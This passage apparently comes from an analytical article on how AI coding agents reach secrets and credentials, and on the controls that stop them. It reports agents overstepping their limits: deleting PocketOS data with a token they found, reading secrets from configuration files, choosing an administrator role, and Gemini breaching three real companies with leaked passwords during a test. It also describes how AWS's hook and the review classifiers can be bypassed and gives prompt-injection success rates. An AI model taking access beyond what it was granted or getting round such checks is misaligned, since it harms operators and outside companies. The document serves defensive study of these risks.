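A second model that reviews actions, such as auto mode's classifier, is only a partial safeguard because it can misjudge an action and some actions never reach it. According to Anthropic's description of the original design, the classifier reviews shell commands but not file reads. In the NordLayer incident, it might therefore have reviewed a command that listed the environment variables but not the earlier reads of the configuration file, if the assistant had used its file-reading tool for them.

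Either the agent's runtime or Railway's servers could have stopped the PocketOS deletion, whatever the model did. The runtime could have kept the agent from opening the file that held the token. The servers could have rejected the request if the token had covered only domains or only the staging environment. Railway did offer narrower tokens, down to a single environment of a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

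Railway has since changed its API so that users can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as they already could on its website. This helps even when an unauthorized person or agent obtains an over-broad token. Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on the user's disk, and lets the user pick which projects the agent can reach. An agent with access to two projects can still use a permitted tool on the wrong one, so his claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

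### AWS's hook

A coding agent with the right access can retrieve a secret from AWS Secrets Manager with a single call, which puts the value in the model's context. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a plugin for Claude Code, Codex and other agents that tries to prevent this by refusing the call and offering an alternative.

The plugin has two parts. The first is a skill that teaches the agent to write a reference, such as `{{resolve:secretsmanager:prod/api-token}}`, where the secret should go. A wrapper program called `asm-exec` then replaces the reference with the value and runs the command. The second part is a hook, code that runs before each tool call. It blocks the known calls for retrieving a secret, whether they come from the command line, a script or an MCP tool, as well as direct requests to the local program that keeps copies of secrets.

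If an agent tries to read a database password, it gets a denial message that points it to `asm-exec`. The agent can then run its query without the password entering the context, so the refusal adds one step.

AWS calls the hook "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary" and says it prevents the most common kind of leak but can't stop every way around it. One reason is that `asm-exec` works only if the user's AWS account has permission to retrieve the secret, so AWS's servers would also answer a direct request. The hook can stop that request only if it recognises it on the user's machine. A command can also print the secret it receives. IronClaw's host patterns tie a secret to a destination, but the AWS documentation describes no such rule.

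The hook covers only AWS's own store, so it wouldn't have stopped NordLayer's assistant from reading a configuration file or its environment variables. It also loads only when a session starts, so someone who installs it during a session has no protection until they restart.

AWS recommends combining the hook with logging, network policies and least-privilege permissions. The permissions matter most because if the agent's account has no right to retrieve the payment key, AWS's servers will refuse the request however the agent phrases it. The hook is useful for secrets the agent needs to use but shouldn't read.

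### Routes that remain open

A runtime that refuses a request for one secret may leave other ways to get the same access:

| Route | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|
| A credential elsewhere in the environment | Isolation, so that each tool can reach only its own files and variables |
| Another tool that holds the grant | Limits on that tool's actions, and a check on who is calling |
| A new credential that the agent can create | An account without the right to create credentials |
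| A working credential published on the internet | Limits on network access, and revocation by the credential's owner |

The first route mattered in both the PocketOS case and NordLayer's first incident. Isolation blocks it if the agent's own shell is isolated too. Operators also have to remove old keys from folders the agent legitimately needs, because the agent can still read those folders.

When one tool is refused a secret, the agent can often legitimately use another. If the runtime refuses to give the weather tool the mail token, the agent may call the mail tool instead, and the user may have wanted an email. But if the operator refused because nobody should send that particular message, the agent can still send it through the mail tool, because the refusal applied only to the weather tool. An attacker can also make the agent a confused deputy by tricking it into misusing its access,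 as in GitLost, a prompt-injection case that GitGuardian discusses. The mail tool therefore needs its own limits, such as a list of permitted recipients.

New credentials are easy to overlook because the operator's list of grants doesn't change. Anthropic describes a case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode blocked the action. The task required creating access, so a ban on doing that would have prevented the work. The operator could instead let the agent propose a role and have a person approve it, or use a cloud service that caps the rights of any new role.

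The Confluence incident needs a slightly different remedy because the employee was involved. If the company wanted to keep AI tools away from certain pages, it had to restrict every kind of access to them, including through API tokens. If it had configured the connection too narrowly, the best fix was to widen it.

### Credentials that strangers left in public

Isolation inside the operator's system doesn't help if an agent can find a working credential on the internet. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that this happened in May 2026, when the Israeli company Irregular was testing the hacking skills of Google's Gemini model. Irregular had told Gemini to get information from a made-up company that shared its name with a real one, and had accidentally left internet access on in a test environment that was meant to be closed.

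In one run, Gemini guessed a password and got into a real company's service. In two others, it found credentials for two more companies in public repositories through web search and used them to get in. Google confirmed the three breaches and said that Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real.

Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) attributes the claim that Gemini stopped to Google, which declined to name the companies or the Gemini version. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities but told the public only after the Wall Street Journal asked. It compared the episode to a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Critics saw a serious failure of containment, which seems the better description because these companies hadn't agreed to be tested.

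The test shows that a model can find and use a stranger's credential without being granted access to it. Gemini's task was to break in, though, so the test is weak evidence of what a model does during office work.

Other developers have reported similar events. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said its models used publicly exposed credentials in a small number of cases during a security evaluation, affecting four accounts on four services. SecurityWeek reports that in one of four incidents Anthropic disclosed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 used a stored password to gain administrator access to an outside system.

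GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, tested how an agent searches for credentials by planting nine in a simulated repository and giving the agent access to it. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that the agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated. It started looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for an assessment of the repository's security. A security review would naturally include a search for credentials, so the result may not carry over to ordinary tasks. The agent declined to use the credentials it found.

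An operator can keep its own agent away from such credentials by limiting which sites the agent can contact. The companies that published them have to revoke them, but many don't. SC Media cites GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the secrets confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Revocation may also need to be very fast. In an attack that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an agent began taking data from a company's vault five minutes after it started searching for leaked secrets.

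### Persistence, injection and malicious tools

A log entry showing that an agent's process read an ungranted secret can have several explanations. The agent may have followed an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page or document. A tool's code may have taken the secret without the model requesting it, as `rankaj` did. Or the agent may have read the secret to finish the user's task, with no attacker involved.

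Anthropic calls the last case overeager behaviour and gives the example of an agent using a credential it happened to find. It treats honest mistakes separately, such as confusing a shared resource with a test one. It also distinguishes misaligned models that pursue their own goals, which Anthropic said it hadn't seen in practice when it introduced auto mode. The PocketOS incident seems to combine persistence with a mistake, since the agent went looking for a token and then misjudged what the deletion would affect. NordLayer's first incident looks like persistence, but the assistant had already learned from the project's instructions to read a file full of secrets.

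A filter for injected instructions wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because no one had injected any. Reviewing plugins wouldn't have helped either. Isolation works in all these cases because it doesn't depend on why a process tries to read a secret. The cause matters more afterwards. After an injection, the operator has to find the text and remove it. If a tool was malicious, the operator has to replace every secret it could have read. If the agent was just persistent, it probably needs a proper tool for the task, or it will search for secrets again.

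Prompt injection is much better measured than persistence. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times against each of several models in July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data, so the success rates aren't specific to credentials.

| Model | With automatic review of actions | Without it |
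|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% (average for Anthropic's latest models) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and used the same browser tools for every model. It didn't test the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI updated its reviewer after the test. A rate of zero in these 72 scenarios doesn't rule out successful attacks in others.

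On persistence, Anthropic cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published document on the model's behaviour and safety. The rates in its auto mode reports mostly measure the classifier, so they don't show how often an agent uses a credential it wasn't granted. For example, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, but that figure doesn't measure how often an agent will make such an attempt.

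Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The rates in ordinary use are presumably much lower, since all these sessions had been flagged. The figures also cover every kind of harm, and a model graded the sessions.

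The four incidents of unauthorised access also cannot be used to calculate a rate. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. The scan missed another set of transcripts, which contained the fourth.

Surveys suggest that unwanted actions are common but don't measure them well. 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies. Forty-seven percent of the developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions buried in a document, web page or other source. Forty percent of developers gave agents access to systems and secrets that continued after the task ended, which leaves more for an agent to find when something goes wrong.

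A fairly cheap experiment could fill the gap. Researchers would give an agent an ordinary task, withhold the token it needs, and leave a fake credential for another purpose within its reach. They would vary only the runtime's response, which could be to refuse the request, report that the token is missing, ask the operator, or offer a suitable tool. Counting how often the agent tried the fake credential would measure its persistence and show whether the wording of a refusal makes any difference.
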